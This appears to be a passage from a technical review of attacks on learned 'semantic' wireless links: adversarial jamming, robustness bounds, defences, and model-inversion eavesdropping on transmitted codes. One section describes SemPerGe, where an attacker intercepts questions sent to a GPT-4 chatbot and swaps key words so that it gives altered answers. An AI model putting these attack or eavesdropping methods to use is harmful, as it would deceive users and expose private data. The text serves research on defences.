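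Other researchers have relaxed the assumption that the attacker knows the networks. *Boosting Physical Layer Black-Box Attacks with Semantic Adversaries in Semantic Communications* (2023) describes an attacker who can make only a limited number of queries and trains a substitute encoder, partly on artificially extended data. The attacker then trains a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator is trained against a discriminator. One term of the generator's loss falls when the classifier outputs a wrong class, and the other falls when the discriminator fails to distinguish perturbed data from ordinary data. A weight sets the balance between damage and concealment. The attacker uses the trained generator against the real system without training it further.

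### Replacing words in a text link

Even the smallest change to text replaces a character or a word, so an attacker cannot alter all of it slightly, as with the pixels of an image. In *SemPerGe*, Anjum, Mitra and colleagues built an attack on text sent between a user and a chatbot. The language model GPT-4 served as the semantic encoder and decoder, shortening questions and answers before transmission and expanding them afterward. The attacker jams the user's question, decodes an intercepted copy and replaces its most significant words with others that fit the grammar but change the meaning. The altered question must reach the chatbot before the sender resends the original. In one example, "What are the ways to control anxiety while driving?" becomes a question about controlling sleep.

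The attack by Anjum and colleagues changed the chatbot's answer in 91.71 percent of cases on general-knowledge questions and 86.19 percent on medical ones. Four older methods, which insert typing errors, synonyms, emojis or dictionary definitions, reached at most 13.25 and 7.03 percent. The gap is less informative than it looks, because the older methods are meant to confuse a network without changing what a human reader understands, whereas this attack changes the question. A chatbot that receives "weight" in place of "height" and gives advice about weight has interpreted its input correctly. The same problem affects a further test on sentiment classifiers, where the attack's success rates were between 61.81 and 73.09 percent. One altered sentence calls a television service "good" instead of "crap", so a classifier that labels it favourable is correct.

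The success criterion is also generous. Anjum and colleagues compare numerical representations of the old and new answers and count an attack as successful if their similarity falls below 0.99. Two of their examples score 0.89 and 0.91, although one gives Germany a false currency and the other only rewords the right answer. A threshold can't separate two cases that close together. The researchers made the chatbot's output deterministic and checked borderline cases by hand, which should remove some of these errors, but the success rate still counts changed answers whether or not they are harmful.

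The currency example shows a weakness specific to semantic links. The user asks about Germany's currency, and the attacker changes the country to Canada. An ordinary chatbot would probably mention Canada in its reply, and the user would notice. The semantic link shortens the reply to "Canadian dollar", which removes the clue that the question was changed. The decoder at the user's end then fills in the rest from the original question, so the user reads that Germany uses the Canadian dollar.

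In a study with 40 participants, 95 percent judged that such false answers fit the original questions. Anjum and colleagues present this as evidence that people don't detect the manipulation, but they asked participants about fit and grammar, not about tampering. A false answer can still fit its question, as "caffeine and upbeat music" fits a question about driving.

The attacker does not need the parameters of the encoder or chatbot, but must intercept and decode the message on the link, block the original and forge a replacement. Encryption would prevent the attacker from decoding the message and an authentication tag would expose the forgery, but the experiment focuses on the semantic layer and leaves encryption aside. Producing the altered text took an average of 0.15 seconds for general questions and 0.74 seconds for medical ones, excluding communication delay. Mobile networks usually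 repeat a damaged transmission within milliseconds, so the attacker would have to keep jamming the repeats until the forgery was ready, which would be conspicuous.

### A 2026 simulation of a 6G link

More recent work moves from single links to the surrounding network. Tahenni, Ahmed Ouameur and colleagues, in *AI Driven Semantic Protocol Attacks on 6G*, simulated a link in 2026 with three kinds of interference. The first changes each value by at most 0.05 before the semantic encoder. The others corrupt up to 15 percent of the facts in a shared knowledge graph and falsify the feedback from which the network learns to route messages. The attacker knows the encoder's architecture but not its trained weights, and acts on the inputs and data feeds, so no jamming signal has to arrive in step with the message. The simulation covers a channel with noise only and two with fading, Rician (with a strong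 direct path) and Rayleigh (without one):

| Measure | Noise only | Rician fading | Rayleigh fading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bit error rate, clean | 5.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Bit error rate, attacked | 8.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 × 10⁻³ | 3.8 × 10⁻³ |
| Speech quality (PESQ), clean | 4.2 | 4.1 | 3.9 |
| Speech quality (PESQ), attacked | 1.8 | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| Signal-to-distortion ratio, clean | 24.5 dB | 22.3 dB | 19.8 dB |
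| Signal-to-distortion ratio, attacked | 11.2 dB | 14.6 dB | 7.4 dB |

PESQ is a standard estimate of how good speech sounds to a listener, with a maximum of about 4.5. All three channels lose a great deal of quality, but the figures are given by channel rather than by attack, so readers can't tell which kind of interference did the damage. The abstract also gives the largest loss in signal-to-distortion ratio as 12.4 dB, but the values for the noise-only channel differ by 13.3 dB.

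The bit error rate rises about 1,600-fold on the noise-only channel, which is stranger because a change made before the encoder should not increase bit errors. The channel code protects whatever bits the encoder produces. Perhaps the falsified feedback led to worse transmission choices, or the simulation counts every difference from the message the sender would otherwise have sent as an error. If these are real transmission errors, an operator would see them, which fits poorly with the condition that the attacks stay below conventional detection thresholds. Tahenni and colleagues also propose a defence that reduces the attacked bit error rate by a factor of 93, which still leaves it about 18 times the clean rate. They have postponed tests on hardware.

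### Adversarial training and its cost

The standard defence follows directly from the attack. In adversarial training, engineers compute a harmful perturbation for each training example and then adjust the receiver so that it gives the right answer despite the perturbation. Written as a formula, with φ for the receiver's parameters, they

minimise over φ the average of max ℓ(*g*(*z* + *n* + δ), *y*), where the maximum is over every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

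The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the worst disturbance within the limit ε, and the outer minimum is the engineer's problem. Training with random noise, by contrast, covers typical disturbances.

Adversarial training can make a classifier less accurate when nobody is jamming. A classifier trained on clean signals uses many faint cues, each of which improves its guesses slightly. An attacker can reverse many of these cues at once with little power, so adversarial training teaches the classifier to rely on fewer, stronger ones. The classifier then loses information that was useful on clean signals. Zhou and colleagues note that standard models often outperform adversarially trained ones when there is no attack, and that a classifier hardened against powerful jamming tends to do poorly when the jamming is weak. Mixing clean examples into the training reduces the drop in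 accuracy, but the result is still one fixed compromise for all levels of jamming.

Their own defence, ROME, lets the receiver adjust the compromise as conditions change. It runs four classifiers, a standard one and three trained against progressively stronger jamming. A detector uses the received signal and the four classifiers' outputs to estimate which of four levels applies, from no jamming to strong jamming. The receiver then averages the outputs, giving most weight to the classifier suited to that level. If the detector rates two neighbouring levels as about equally likely, both classifiers contribute about equally, so confusing those levels has little effect on the result.

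In tests on CIFAR-10, ROME was more accurate than ordinary adversarial training, mixed adversarial training and a GAN-inspired defence, both without jamming and with jamming at −15 to −1 dB relative to the signal. The GAN-inspired defence also trains a jamming detector, but does not use it to guide the receiver in operation. When ROME was trained at a signal-to-noise ratio of 13 dB and tested at 1 dB, its accuracy fell by at most 8.10 percent. Fading made the detector less reliable but also disrupted the jamming, and at high jamming power ROME did better on fading channels than on a channel with only noise.

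This flexibility makes the receiver larger. Four classifiers plus the detector have 11.09 million parameters, six times the 1.84 million in a single classifier. Processing an image, including the encoder's work, takes about 33 microseconds on a graphics card, roughly twice as long as with a single classifier. That delay is small, but the difference might matter more on a cheap sensor with no graphics card.

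An attacker who knows about the defence is a harder test. Zhang, Liang and colleagues warn that detection-based defences are often brittle when attackers optimise against the detector. Zhou and colleagues tested this by training their generator against all four classifiers and the detector, while the defender trained only on a different, publicly known attack. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 7 dB, the detector still identified the right jamming level 62.22 percent of the time on CIFAR-10 and 70.91 percent on MNIST, compared with 25 percent for guessing among four equally common levels. But the four classifiers' accuracies moved closer together, because the generator had learned to mislead them all about equally. ROME depends on having a better classifier to switch to, so it has less to gain against such an attacker. Zhou and colleagues' mathematical analysis doesn't remove this problem, because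 it assumes the detector is usually right about the jamming level.

ROME also defends against only one of the two attack routes in the digit experiment, because its detector checks for a foreign signal on top of a legitimate one. If an attacker alters the scene in front of the camera, the encoder produces the misleading code and the radio signal contains no jamming to detect. Protection against that attack would have to include the encoder, which ROME leaves unchanged.

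## Whether learned links are easier to disrupt than conventional ones

Most researchers expect semantic links to be more fragile than conventional ones, because small computed perturbations can mislead neural networks. *A Survey on Semantic Communication Networks* (2024) describes this weakness as inherited from deep learning. But an attacker can also study a conventional link's decoder. Comparing the two therefore requires attacks designed for each kind of link, and few researchers have made that comparison.

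Sadeghi and Larsson (2019) made an early comparison in *Physical Adversarial Attacks Against End-to-End Autoencoder Communication Systems*. They compared a neural link with a conventional one that used a Hamming code, a simple error-correcting code. Both links sent one of 16 possible messages in seven channel uses. Under a perturbation with a quarter of the signal's power, the neural link made more errors. *A Robust Adversarial Network-Based End-to-End Communications System With Strong Generalization Ability* (2021) repeated the claim that neural links are easier to disrupt, and Ho, Lang and colleagues (2026) were still concerned about such links in *Evolutionary-based Transfer Learning for Physical Attack on End-to-End Autoencoder Communications*. However, Sadeghi and Larsson had computed their perturbation on a neural network. It harmed the Hamming code about as much as random jamming did,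 as one would expect from a perturbation that ignores the code's structure. But the conventional link also made fewer errors than the neural link under random jamming, which the choice of perturbation can't explain.

*On the Fragility of AI-Based Channel Decoders under Small Channel Perturbations* (Lei, Jalali and colleagues, 2026) kept conventional error-correcting codes and replaced only the decoder with a neural network. On a 121-bit code, a neural decoder called ECCT failed on one message in 11,000 in ordinary noise and one in 17 under a computed perturbation. A conventional decoder's failures rose only from one in 15,000 to one in 10,000, but the perturbation was computed for ECCT, not for the conventional decoder. The perturbation may also have been stronger than stated. The paper gives its energy as a thousandth of the signal's, which would raise the total noise by about half a percent,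 yet random disturbances of the same size tripled ECCT's failures.

In *Unanticipated Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Communication* (March 2026), Zhang, Shao and colleagues designed a separate attack for each kind of link and reached the opposite conclusion, that learned links are harder to disrupt. In their main examples, causing the same distortion took 14 to 16 times as much attack power against DeepJSCC as against a conventional link. They also offer a mathematical explanation.

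### A lower bound on the attacker's power

Let *D* be the total squared error of a rebuilt picture, so that √*D* is the length of the error. Let *G* be the decoder's greatest sensitivity to its input, which means that a change of length 1 in the received signal moves the output by at most *G*. A perturbation of power ρ has length √ρ and can therefore move the output by at most *G*√ρ. If the error had length √*D*₀ before the attack, it has at most length √*D*₀ + *G*√ρ afterward. An attacker who wants a total squared error of *D*\* therefore needs

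√ρ ≥ (√*D*\* − √*D*₀) / *G*

The next step replaces *D*₀ with something the engineers know. Over *N* channel uses with noise power σ² in each, the noise has a typical length of √(*N*σ²), so it can move the output by about *G*√(*N*σ²) at most. If noise is the only source of error, √*D*₀ can't exceed this value, and substituting it gives the bound:

ρ ≥ (√*D*\*/*G* − √(*N*σ²))²

Zhang, Shao and colleagues derive this bound from a linear approximation of the decoder, which is reliable only for small perturbations. It also applies only while √*D*\*/*G* is larger than √(*N*σ²). Otherwise the difference in the brackets is negative, and squaring it gives a positive number that is not a valid bound.

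In their image test, each picture has 3,072 values and the link has 768 channel uses. The target is a mean squared error of about 0.032, so *D*\* is about 97 and √*D*\* about 9.86. The signal has a total power of 768. With an assumed noise power of 0.1 per channel use, √(*N*σ²) is about 8.76. The researchers do not report *G* for their decoder, so the values in this table are only illustrative:

| Assumed *G* | √*D*\*/*G* | Difference from 8.76 | Guaranteed minimum attack power |
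|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 19.7 | 10.9 | About 120, or 16 percent of the signal's power |
| 1 | 9.9 | 1.1 | About 1.2, or 0.16 percent |
| 2 | 4.9 | −3.8 | None, although the formula gives 15 |

Doubling the decoder's sensitivity *G* from 0.5 to 1 reduces the guarantee a hundredfold, and the guarantee disappears when *G* exceeds about 1.12. A decoder that restores two random CIFAR-10 pictures accurately cannot have a *G* much below 0.5, because the pictures are typically about 19 units apart, while the limit on transmit power keeps their codes typically no more than 39 apart.

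The bound is also somewhat too favorable to DeepJSCC. Even without noise, 768 numbers can't carry every detail of 3,072, so some error remains, but the published proof leaves this error out. If the remaining mean squared error is 0.001, which would still give a good picture, the guarantee for *G* = 0.5 falls from 120 to about 55, and the one for *G* = 1 disappears.

### Does training on noise keep the decoder smooth?

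DeepJSCC trains on noisy codes. A decoder that overreacts to small changes in those codes produces bad pictures and raises the loss, so training makes the decoder less sensitive to noise. Zhang, Shao and colleagues argue that this keeps *G* small and gives the link some unintended resistance to attack.

The argument is plausible, but although a small *G* limits the damage from noise, a decoder can have low average sensitivity and still have a large *G*. In the paper's formula, the error due to noise is σ² times the sum of the squared sensitivities in all directions. Suppose a decoder has a sensitivity of 0.5 in each of 768 directions, which makes the sum 192. Raising the sensitivity in one direction to 5 adds about 25 to the sum, so noise causes only 13 percent more error and training does little to correct it. But *G*, the greatest sensitivity, is now 5, and an attacker who finds that direction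 faces no guaranteed minimum.

Other experiments suggest that this gap matters. ECCT failed under computed perturbations even though it had been trained on noise at a range of strengths. The digit experiment and *Will 6G be Semantic Communications?* (2024) showed a similar contrast between Gaussian noise and computed perturbations. DeepJSCC may be less sensitive than ECCT, because its decoder outputs pictures, which can change gradually, whereas ECCT has to make sharp decisions about bits. Measuring the trained DeepJSCC decoder's sensitivity at the received signals would help settle the question, and the largest value would be more informative than the average.

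### The bound for conventional links

To compare the two kinds of link, Zhang, Shao and colleagues also need an upper limit on the power needed to disrupt the conventional one. They consider an attacker who adds Gaussian noise. The noise reduces the channel's capacity, the number of bits it can carry reliably, and Shannon's theory gives the lowest distortion possible at that capacity. The attack succeeds once this lowest distortion reaches *D*\*. They conclude that DeepJSCC is more robust whenever the guaranteed minimum power needed to disrupt it is at least as high as this upper limit.

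But Shannon's limit applies to every method of sending pictures over the channel, including jointly trained networks. Any Gaussian noise strong enough to force the conventional link to *D*\* by this argument would also force DeepJSCC there, so the power needed against DeepJSCC can't exceed the limit calculated for the conventional link. If both bounds are correct, DeepJSCC's guaranteed minimum jamming power can't be higher than that limit, and comparing the two can't show that DeepJSCC is strictly more robust.

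Another problem arises at high distortion. The entropy power of a source measures how unpredictable it is, expressed as the variance of equally unpredictable Gaussian noise. Shannon's theory implies that a receiver needs at least (*M*/2) log₂(*M*Θ/*D*\*) bits to reach distortion *D*\*, where *M* is the number of values in the source and Θ is its entropy power per value. When *D*\* exceeds *M*Θ, this expression is negative, which means the target is loose enough that the formula no longer requires any bits. Zhang, Shao and colleagues instead interpret the result as a required rate above the channel's capacity and conclude that the conventional link can't achieve the target.

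The same mistake affects the limit on attack power. As *D*\* approaches *M*Θ from below, the calculated power grows without bound, because ever stronger noise is needed to guarantee so much distortion. Just above *M*Θ the formula jumps to a negative number, which the researchers treat as evidence for DeepJSCC's robustness, although the method gives no upper limit there. They also count very low distortions in its favour because the conventional link can't reach them even without an attack, but DeepJSCC can't reach them either. The mathematics helps explain how a smooth decoder could resist an attack, but only the experiments can support the claim that DeepJSCC is more robust than a conventional link.

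### The attacks on pictures and channel reports

The conventional link in the image test compressed CIFAR-10 pictures with BPG, an efficient image format, and protected them with a low-density parity-check (LDPC) code, which adds redundant bits so that many small groups of bits must satisfy parity checks. The decoder repeatedly revises its estimates until every check passes. The learned link, DeepJSCC, was trained on 50,000 pictures, and both links were tested on another 10,000. The attacker knew everything about each link, saw the received signal, and looked for the least power needed to reduce the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a logarithmic measure of picture quality, to 15 dB.

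Against DeepJSCC, the researchers followed the gradient of the distortion in small steps until the picture was bad enough. That method doesn't work directly on an LDPC decoder because its decisions are discrete. For LDPC, they used the code's structure to identify bits likely to cause decoding failures, directed more of the perturbation at them, and stopped when decoding failed.

The comparison was repeated with reports of channel state information, using simulated channels for a base station with 32 antennas. The target error was about 2.5 percent of the data's energy.

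| Test | Power needed against DeepJSCC | Power needed against the conventional link | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures, signal-to-noise ratio 12 dB | 0.11 | 0.0075 | About 14 |
| Channel reports, signal-to-noise ratio 10 dB | 0.5 | 0.031 | About 16 |

The paper doesn't state the unit of these powers, but they are probably averages per channel use. In that case, the attacker needed 11 percent of the signal's power against DeepJSCC and 0.75 percent against the conventional link. The powers can hardly be totals, because flipping a single bit received at normal strength would take about 0.5 in the picture test, far more than the conventional link's 0.0075. The ratio between the two powers is the same in either unit.

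The structure-aware attack improves on earlier comparisons. A more general attack, which learned by trial and error where to add noise, needed about 0.022 against the same conventional link, three times as much as the structure-aware attack. With the general attack alone, DeepJSCC would have appeared only five times as robust as the conventional link. Researchers who tested conventional codes with perturbations computed for neural networks probably overestimated those codes' resistance by even more.

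The DeepJSCC figure may be an overestimate for the same reason. It is the power that one attack used, and a better attack might need less. The researchers' other attack on DeepJSCC, adapted from a standard method by Carlini and Wagner, needed more power, but its printed formula favors low distortion when it should favor high distortion, probably because of a misprint. If the program contained the same error, the comparison would not show how close the main attack came to the minimum power needed.

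The size of the advantage also depends on the 15 dB target. A conventional link stays near its normal quality until decoding fails, so an attacker aiming for a milder 20 dB still has to cause a complete failure, which takes the same power. DeepJSCC degrades gradually, so milder damage takes less power. If its pictures have a PSNR of 25 dB before the attack and the error grows in proportion to the perturbation's length, reaching 20 dB takes about an eighth of the power needed to reach 15 dB. DeepJSCC's advantage would then shrink from a factor of 14 to about 2.

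The channel-report test has a different problem. The conventional link keeps 256 coefficients at eight bits each, or 2,048 bits in total. But 256 channel uses can carry only about 850 information bits, even with the densest modulation and lightest error correction in the test. Either the conventional link used more bandwidth than DeepJSCC, or the description omits a compression step. The factor of 16 is therefore weaker evidence than the factor of 14.

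Both tests also let the attacker see the received signal, which a real jammer could not. The attacker therefore knows which bits the receiver's noise has already weakened and can flip them with little power. Without this knowledge, both attacks would be harder, perhaps especially the one on the conventional link, whose method depends heavily on finding weak bits.

### Why low distortion can still mean a wrong decision

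Zhang, Shao and colleagues measured distortion, whereas the earlier attacks, such as Sagduyu and colleagues' test on handwritten digits, targeted a classifier's decision. *Physical-layer Adversarial Robustness for Deep Learning-based Semantic Communications* (2023) also describes interference designed to make the receiver's classifier give a wrong answer. It can be hard to make a decoder produce a badly distorted picture but easy to make the same decoder produce a slightly altered one that the classifier misreads.

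Research on image classifiers commonly limits an attacker to changing each CIFAR-10 pixel value by at most 8/255. Undefended classifiers usually fail almost completely within this limit, yet the total squared error is at most about 3, compared with the 97 needed in the distortion test. If DeepJSCC's output changes in proportion to the perturbation, an error of 3 would take about a thirtieth of the power, or roughly 0.003 per channel use. That is less than half of what the researchers needed to break the conventional link. This estimate may understate the power needed, because a decoder trained on natural pictures might be unable to reproduce the exact pattern that fools the classifier. Even so, the 14-fold advantage in distortion could disappear when the attacker wants a wrong label.

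The two measures can also disagree in the other direction. Brightening every pixel by 0.18, on a scale from 0 to 1, gives a PSNR of about 15 dB if no pixel reaches the maximum. The attack has succeeded by the test's standard, although a driver could still read the stop sign, and a reasonably robust classifier probably could too.

The effect of a defence also depends on the task. Slim, Tajeddine and colleagues (2026), in *Where to Defend?*, tried adversarial training at different stages of a text link based on DeepSC. For reconstruction, training against perturbations at the encoder's output gave the largest gain against attacks at that point. For classification, three of the four defences produced networks that gave the same answer to every message. Only the defence at the channel encoder, where the code shrinks from 128 numbers to 16, avoided this.

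*TwinViT-DeepJSCC* (Fallahreyhani, Azmi and colleagues, 2026) measures both PSNR and classification accuracy, because an accurate picture may still lose the details that identify its class. Under a strong attack on the source image, its defence raised PSNR by up to 9.5 dB over the comparison systems and accuracy by up to about 38 percentage points over an undefended link. The tests also include attacks over the radio channel and give all systems the same number of channel uses. However, the main results compare only learned links, so they do not show whether a conventional link would do better.

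A direct comparison would add a conventional link with BPG and an LDPC code to such a test, followed by a classifier trained on that link's normal output. Both links would have the same bandwidth and transmit power, and researchers would optimise a separate attack on each to cause wrong labels rather than distortion. On the conventional link, the attacker would also need power to attack any retransmissions. The researchers would plot wrong labels and missing answers separately against total attack power. Counting both as the same error would give a conventional link that visibly failed to deliver a picture the same score as a learned link that delivered the wrong sign.

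## What an eavesdropper can learn from latent codes

An encoder that makes meaning easy for one receiver to recover also makes it easy for others. Training rewards codes that a decoder can decode despite noise, and an ordinary loss does not penalize codes that a second decoder can also decode. Someone who intercepts the roadside camera's code therefore gets a compact representation of the picture's most useful features, with much of the irrelevant detail already removed.

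*The Model Inversion Eavesdropping Attack in Semantic Communication Systems* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2023) argues that semantic links leak more than conventional ones, partly because the redundant bits in a conventional transmission offer some privacy. That reason is doubtful, since error-correcting redundancy helps an eavesdropper as much as the receiver, and anyone can open an unencrypted JPEG. Two other differences matter more. Conventional links usually carry encrypted bits, while analogue codes are hard to encrypt. DeepJSCC also degrades gradually, so an eavesdropper can still recover a worse picture at a distance where a conventional decoder would fail completely.

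### Four kinds of leakage

The most direct attack is model inversion, in which the eavesdropper reconstructs the source picture from its code. *Towards Secure Semantic Transmission In the Era of GenAI* (2025) distinguishes this from an inference attack, which deduces a private fact from the signal without reconstructing the source. *Semantic-Enabled 6G Communication* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives gender and skin tone as examples of what could be inferred from a picture of a face. An eavesdropper can train a classifier on codes labelled with such an attribute, and the classifier may succeed even when the codes are too poor to yield a recognisable picture.

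Membership inference reveals whether a particular record was in the training data. The leak comes from the trained networks rather than from transmitted messages. Networks usually fit their training examples slightly better than new ones, so someone who has the encoder and decoder can pass a picture through both and measure the error. If unseen pictures typically give an error of 0.004 and this one gives 0.002, it was probably in the training set. If a hospital trained its encoder only on patients with a certain disease, anyone who learns that a patient's record was in the training set also learns that the patient has the disease.

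A shared knowledge base can leak private facts through its answers. Suppose a hospital ward's knowledge base reports only how many patients take insulin, and the number rises from seven to eight on the day a neighbour is admitted. Anyone who checked the count before and after the admission can guess the neighbour's diagnosis, even though nobody transmitted it. A text system that sends only what the knowledge base lacks might also leak information through message length. An outsider who can get a sentence sent and see the packet's size could tell from a very short packet that the knowledge base already held the fact.

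Experiments on semantic links have focused on reconstructing images. Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy-Preserving Semantic Communications via Multi-Task Learning and Adversarial Perturbations*, list attribute and membership inference as future work. Chen and colleagues, in their survey of digital links, treat the knowledge base as a point of attack but do not measure what it leaks.

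### Model inversion step by step

In a 2023 experiment, Chen and colleagues sent celebrity face images from the CelebA dataset over a simulated DeepJSCC link. The eavesdropper received the same signal as the legitimate receiver, but through a separate channel with its own noise.

An eavesdropper who knows the encoder *f* can search for a picture whose code matches the intercepted signal *r*:

minimise over *x*′ the sum ‖*f*(*x*′) − *r*‖² + λ*T*(*x*′)

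The search begins with a blank picture. The attacker encodes it, measures how far the result is from *r*, computes the gradient with respect to the pixels, and adjusts the pixels to reduce the difference. Repeating this many times turns the blank picture into a face. Because the encoder discards detail, many pictures have nearly the same code, and most of them look like static. The term *T*, weighted by λ, steers the search toward smooth pictures by penalising the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels.

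An eavesdropper who doesn't know the encoder's parameters needs to be able to run the encoder. The attacker feeds it known pictures, records the signals it produces, and trains an inverse network to turn each signal back into its picture. The network can then convert any newly intercepted signal into a picture in one pass. *Diffusion-aided Task-oriented Semantic Communications with Model Inversion Attack* (2025) likewise assumes that the attacker first queries the transmitter and then intercepts signals. Query access is plausible for a mass-market product such as a camera, because the attacker can buy an identical one.

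Chen and colleagues trained separate DeepJSCC models for main-channel signal-to-noise ratios of 0, 10 and 20 dB. The table gives the results for the 20 dB model. SSIM measures structural similarity and is 1 for identical pictures.

| Who rebuilds the picture | Signal-to-noise ratio | PSNR | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate receiver | 20 dB | 33.28 dB | 0.80 |
| Eavesdropper who knows the encoder | 0 dB | 18.58 dB | 0.32 |
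| Eavesdropper who knows the encoder | 10 dB | 20.56 dB | 0.43 |
| Eavesdropper who knows the encoder | 20 dB | 20.84 dB | 0.46 |
| Eavesdropper with queries only | 0 dB | 22.85 dB | 0.46 |
| Eavesdropper with queries only | 10 dB | 24.33 dB | 0.56 |
| Eavesdropper with queries only | 20 dB | 24.41 dB | 0.61 |

Channel noise gives little protection. When the signal-to-noise ratio falls from 20 to 0 dB, the noise power rises a hundredfold, but the squared error of the query-based attack rises by only 43 percent. Distance alone would therefore not keep an eavesdropper from seeing a face.

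The black-box attacker also got better pictures than the white-box attacker, despite knowing less. The inverse network had been trained on thousands of faces, while the search from a blank picture relied only on the assumption that pictures tend to be smooth. But a white-box attacker can also train an inverse network by running the encoder on a collection of faces. The lower figures for the white-box attack therefore reflect the method Chen and colleagues chose, and a white-box eavesdropper can always do at least as well as a black-box one.

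Even the better attack produced pictures with nearly eight times the squared error of the receiver's. Its inverse network had only one upsampling layer and two convolutional layers, so a larger one would probably have narrowed the gap. The test also had a flaw that may have favoured the attacks. Chen and colleagues had trained the inverse network on CelebA's test pictures, so they tested the attacks on the dataset's training pictures. DeepJSCC had probably learned from those same pictures, which may have made them easier to rebuild than new ones. The researchers judged by eye that the results were recognisable, but did not test whether anyone could be identified.

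### Identifying the people in rebuilt pictures

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran that test in *Towards Secure Semantic Communications in the Presence of Intelligent Eavesdroppers*. The group, which includes three of the 2023 authors, trained DeepJSCC on 28,000 faces and tested it on 2,000 others. They then used ArcFace, a face recognition system, to check whether each rebuilt face matched the person in the original.

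They repeated both earlier attacks and added a version of each that uses a generative network trained to produce faces. When the encoder is known, the attacker adjusts the generator's input, rather than individual pixels, until the encoding of the resulting face matches the intercepted signal. Every candidate is a realistic face, so the search cannot produce random noise. In the query-based version, the inverse network outputs settings for the generator instead of a picture.

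At a signal-to-noise ratio of 5 dB, ArcFace matched faces reconstructed by the plain white-box search to the right person in more than 80 percent of cases, and those from the other three attacks in 100 percent. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 0 dB, the search's reconstructions had a PSNR of only about 15 dB on a channel with noise alone, and about 10 dB with Rayleigh fading. In Zhang, Shao and colleagues' comparison of learned and conventional links, a jammer had succeeded in ruining the picture at a PSNR of 15 dB, so a picture that is useless to its receiver can still identify the person in it.

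A face generator always produces a convincing face, even when it is the wrong one, so looking at the pictures would not have been enough to tell whether they showed the right person. A later test in the same paper suggests that ArcFace was not accepting false matches too easily. When Tang and colleagues hid the private face behind another person's, ArcFace matched none of the rebuilt pictures to the hidden person.

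In independent work, Narimani Kenari, Cordeschi and Grieco (*KAP-DJSCC*, 2025) trained an eavesdropper's decoder on 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures. Without a defence, its pictures were nearly as good as the legitimate receiver's. This supports the suspicion that a weak inverse network caused the gap in 2023, although the two experiments used different pictures.

Tang and colleagues' white-box attacker knows how the radio channel has changed the signal, which a stranger may not. *When Eavesdroppers Reason* (2026) drops this assumption and considers a former legitimate user who kept the encoder but has to recover both the picture and the channel. This is harder because the received signal depends on the product of the picture's code and the channel, so a strong code over a weak channel can produce the same signal as a weak code over a strong one. The attacker can still use the encoder and outside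 generative models, which help rule out implausible pictures.

### How far encryption helps

Encryption seems the obvious answer, and for digital codes in transit it largely is, although packet sizes and timing remain visible.

Analogue DeepJSCC is harder to encrypt, because ordinary ciphers work on bits. Designers can quantise the code first, but with many block ciphers one wrong bit then garbles the whole received block. A stream cipher limits the damage to that bit. According to Tang and colleagues, Tung and Gündüz combined quantisation with public-key encryption without losing much performance. Narimani Kenari and colleagues object that quantising loses information. In 2023, Chen and colleagues rejected ordinary encryption because of the computation it requires. That objection looks weaker, since a neural encoder usually does far more arithmetic than an ordinary cipher needs for a few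 hundred numbers.

Encryption also protects only against people without the key, so it does not stop a curious receiver. Malware on the vehicle can read the code after decryption, and a former user may still have a valid key if nobody revoked it. An authorised user can query the shared knowledge base even over a perfectly encrypted connection, and membership inference needs only the networks, which may ship with every device. Tang and colleagues mention one design that uses homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data. Such a design could in principle hide the picture from a server that processes it, but whoever decrypts the result still learns what the result reveals.

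### Scrambling the code with a key

Several groups have looked for a lighter method that tolerates noise. Chen and colleagues shuffled the rows of the code and exchanged some of them with rows from another picture's code. The sender and receiver hold secret lists of shuffles, and the sender uses a short encrypted message to indicate which one to undo. With both steps in place, the query-based attack's average PSNR was between 11.3 and 13.2 dB, and the pictures were unrecognisable. With shuffling alone, some faces were still recognisable. Exchanging rows alone left most faces recognisable even though some averages were as low as about 9 dB, so a low average PSNR is poor evidence of privacy. Narimani Kenari and colleagues criticise the method for doubling the amount of data, but it does so only when a picture is sent by itself and needs a dummy partner. When several pictures are waiting, the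 next one can serve as the partner.

Narimani Kenari and colleagues instead rotate the whole code. The sender and receiver agree on a secret number through a Diffie–Hellman exchange, a procedure for computing a shared secret from public messages, and use it to generate a rotation matrix *Q*. The sender multiplies the code by the transpose of *Q*, and the receiver multiplies by *Q* to undo the rotation. Rotations preserve lengths, so undoing one does not amplify the noise. The receiver's pictures were almost as good as without the rotation.

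The eavesdropper's PSNR fell by up to 51.7 percent. It fell by up to 30.1 percent when the attacker guessed a random key and trained a decoder on codes rotated with it. These percentages are hard to interpret because decibels are logarithmic, so the same percentage fall can mean different increases in error. A 30 percent fall from 30 to 21 dB multiplies the squared error by about eight, while a 30 percent fall from 20 to 14 dB multiplies it by about four.

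Solving for the key is also a better way to attack a rotation than guessing it. If the code has 100 values and the key stays the same, about 100 known pictures with their transmitted codes give enough equations to solve for *Q*, apart from errors due to noise. Anyone can hold known pictures in front of a roadside camera. Rotating two codes with the same key also preserves the angle between them, so an eavesdropper who cannot rebuild either picture can still tell whether the scene has changed. A new key for every message would prevent both attacks, but the two ends would have to stay synchronised. The researchers also acknowledge that, without authentication, the basic key exchange lets an attacker in the middle agree on one key with the sender and another with the receiver.

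*RepObE* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) rearranges the rows and columns of its 28-by-28 feature maps and shifts them by secret amounts. This gives about 7 × 10⁶¹ possible keys, more than a standard 128-bit cipher has. But the number of keys is a poor measure of the method's strength, because scrambling moves the values in the code without changing them. An eavesdropper who can compare the code of a known picture with its scrambled version can see where the values went. Even without a known picture, an eavesdropper can measure simple statistics, which scrambling preserves. If night scenes have smaller values than day scenes, for example, scrambling will not hide the time of day.

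Lin and colleagues report an improvement of more than 2 percent in "resisting model inversion attacks" on handwritten digits. However, the accuracies they give are for the legitimate receiver, and their evidence of resistance to inversion is a few sample pictures. The accuracies do show that scrambling makes the receiver only slightly less accurate. On CIFAR-10 with Rayleigh fading, accuracy rose from 90.2 to 91.5 percent as the channel improved, compared with 92.0 percent for JPEG2000 on the best channel.

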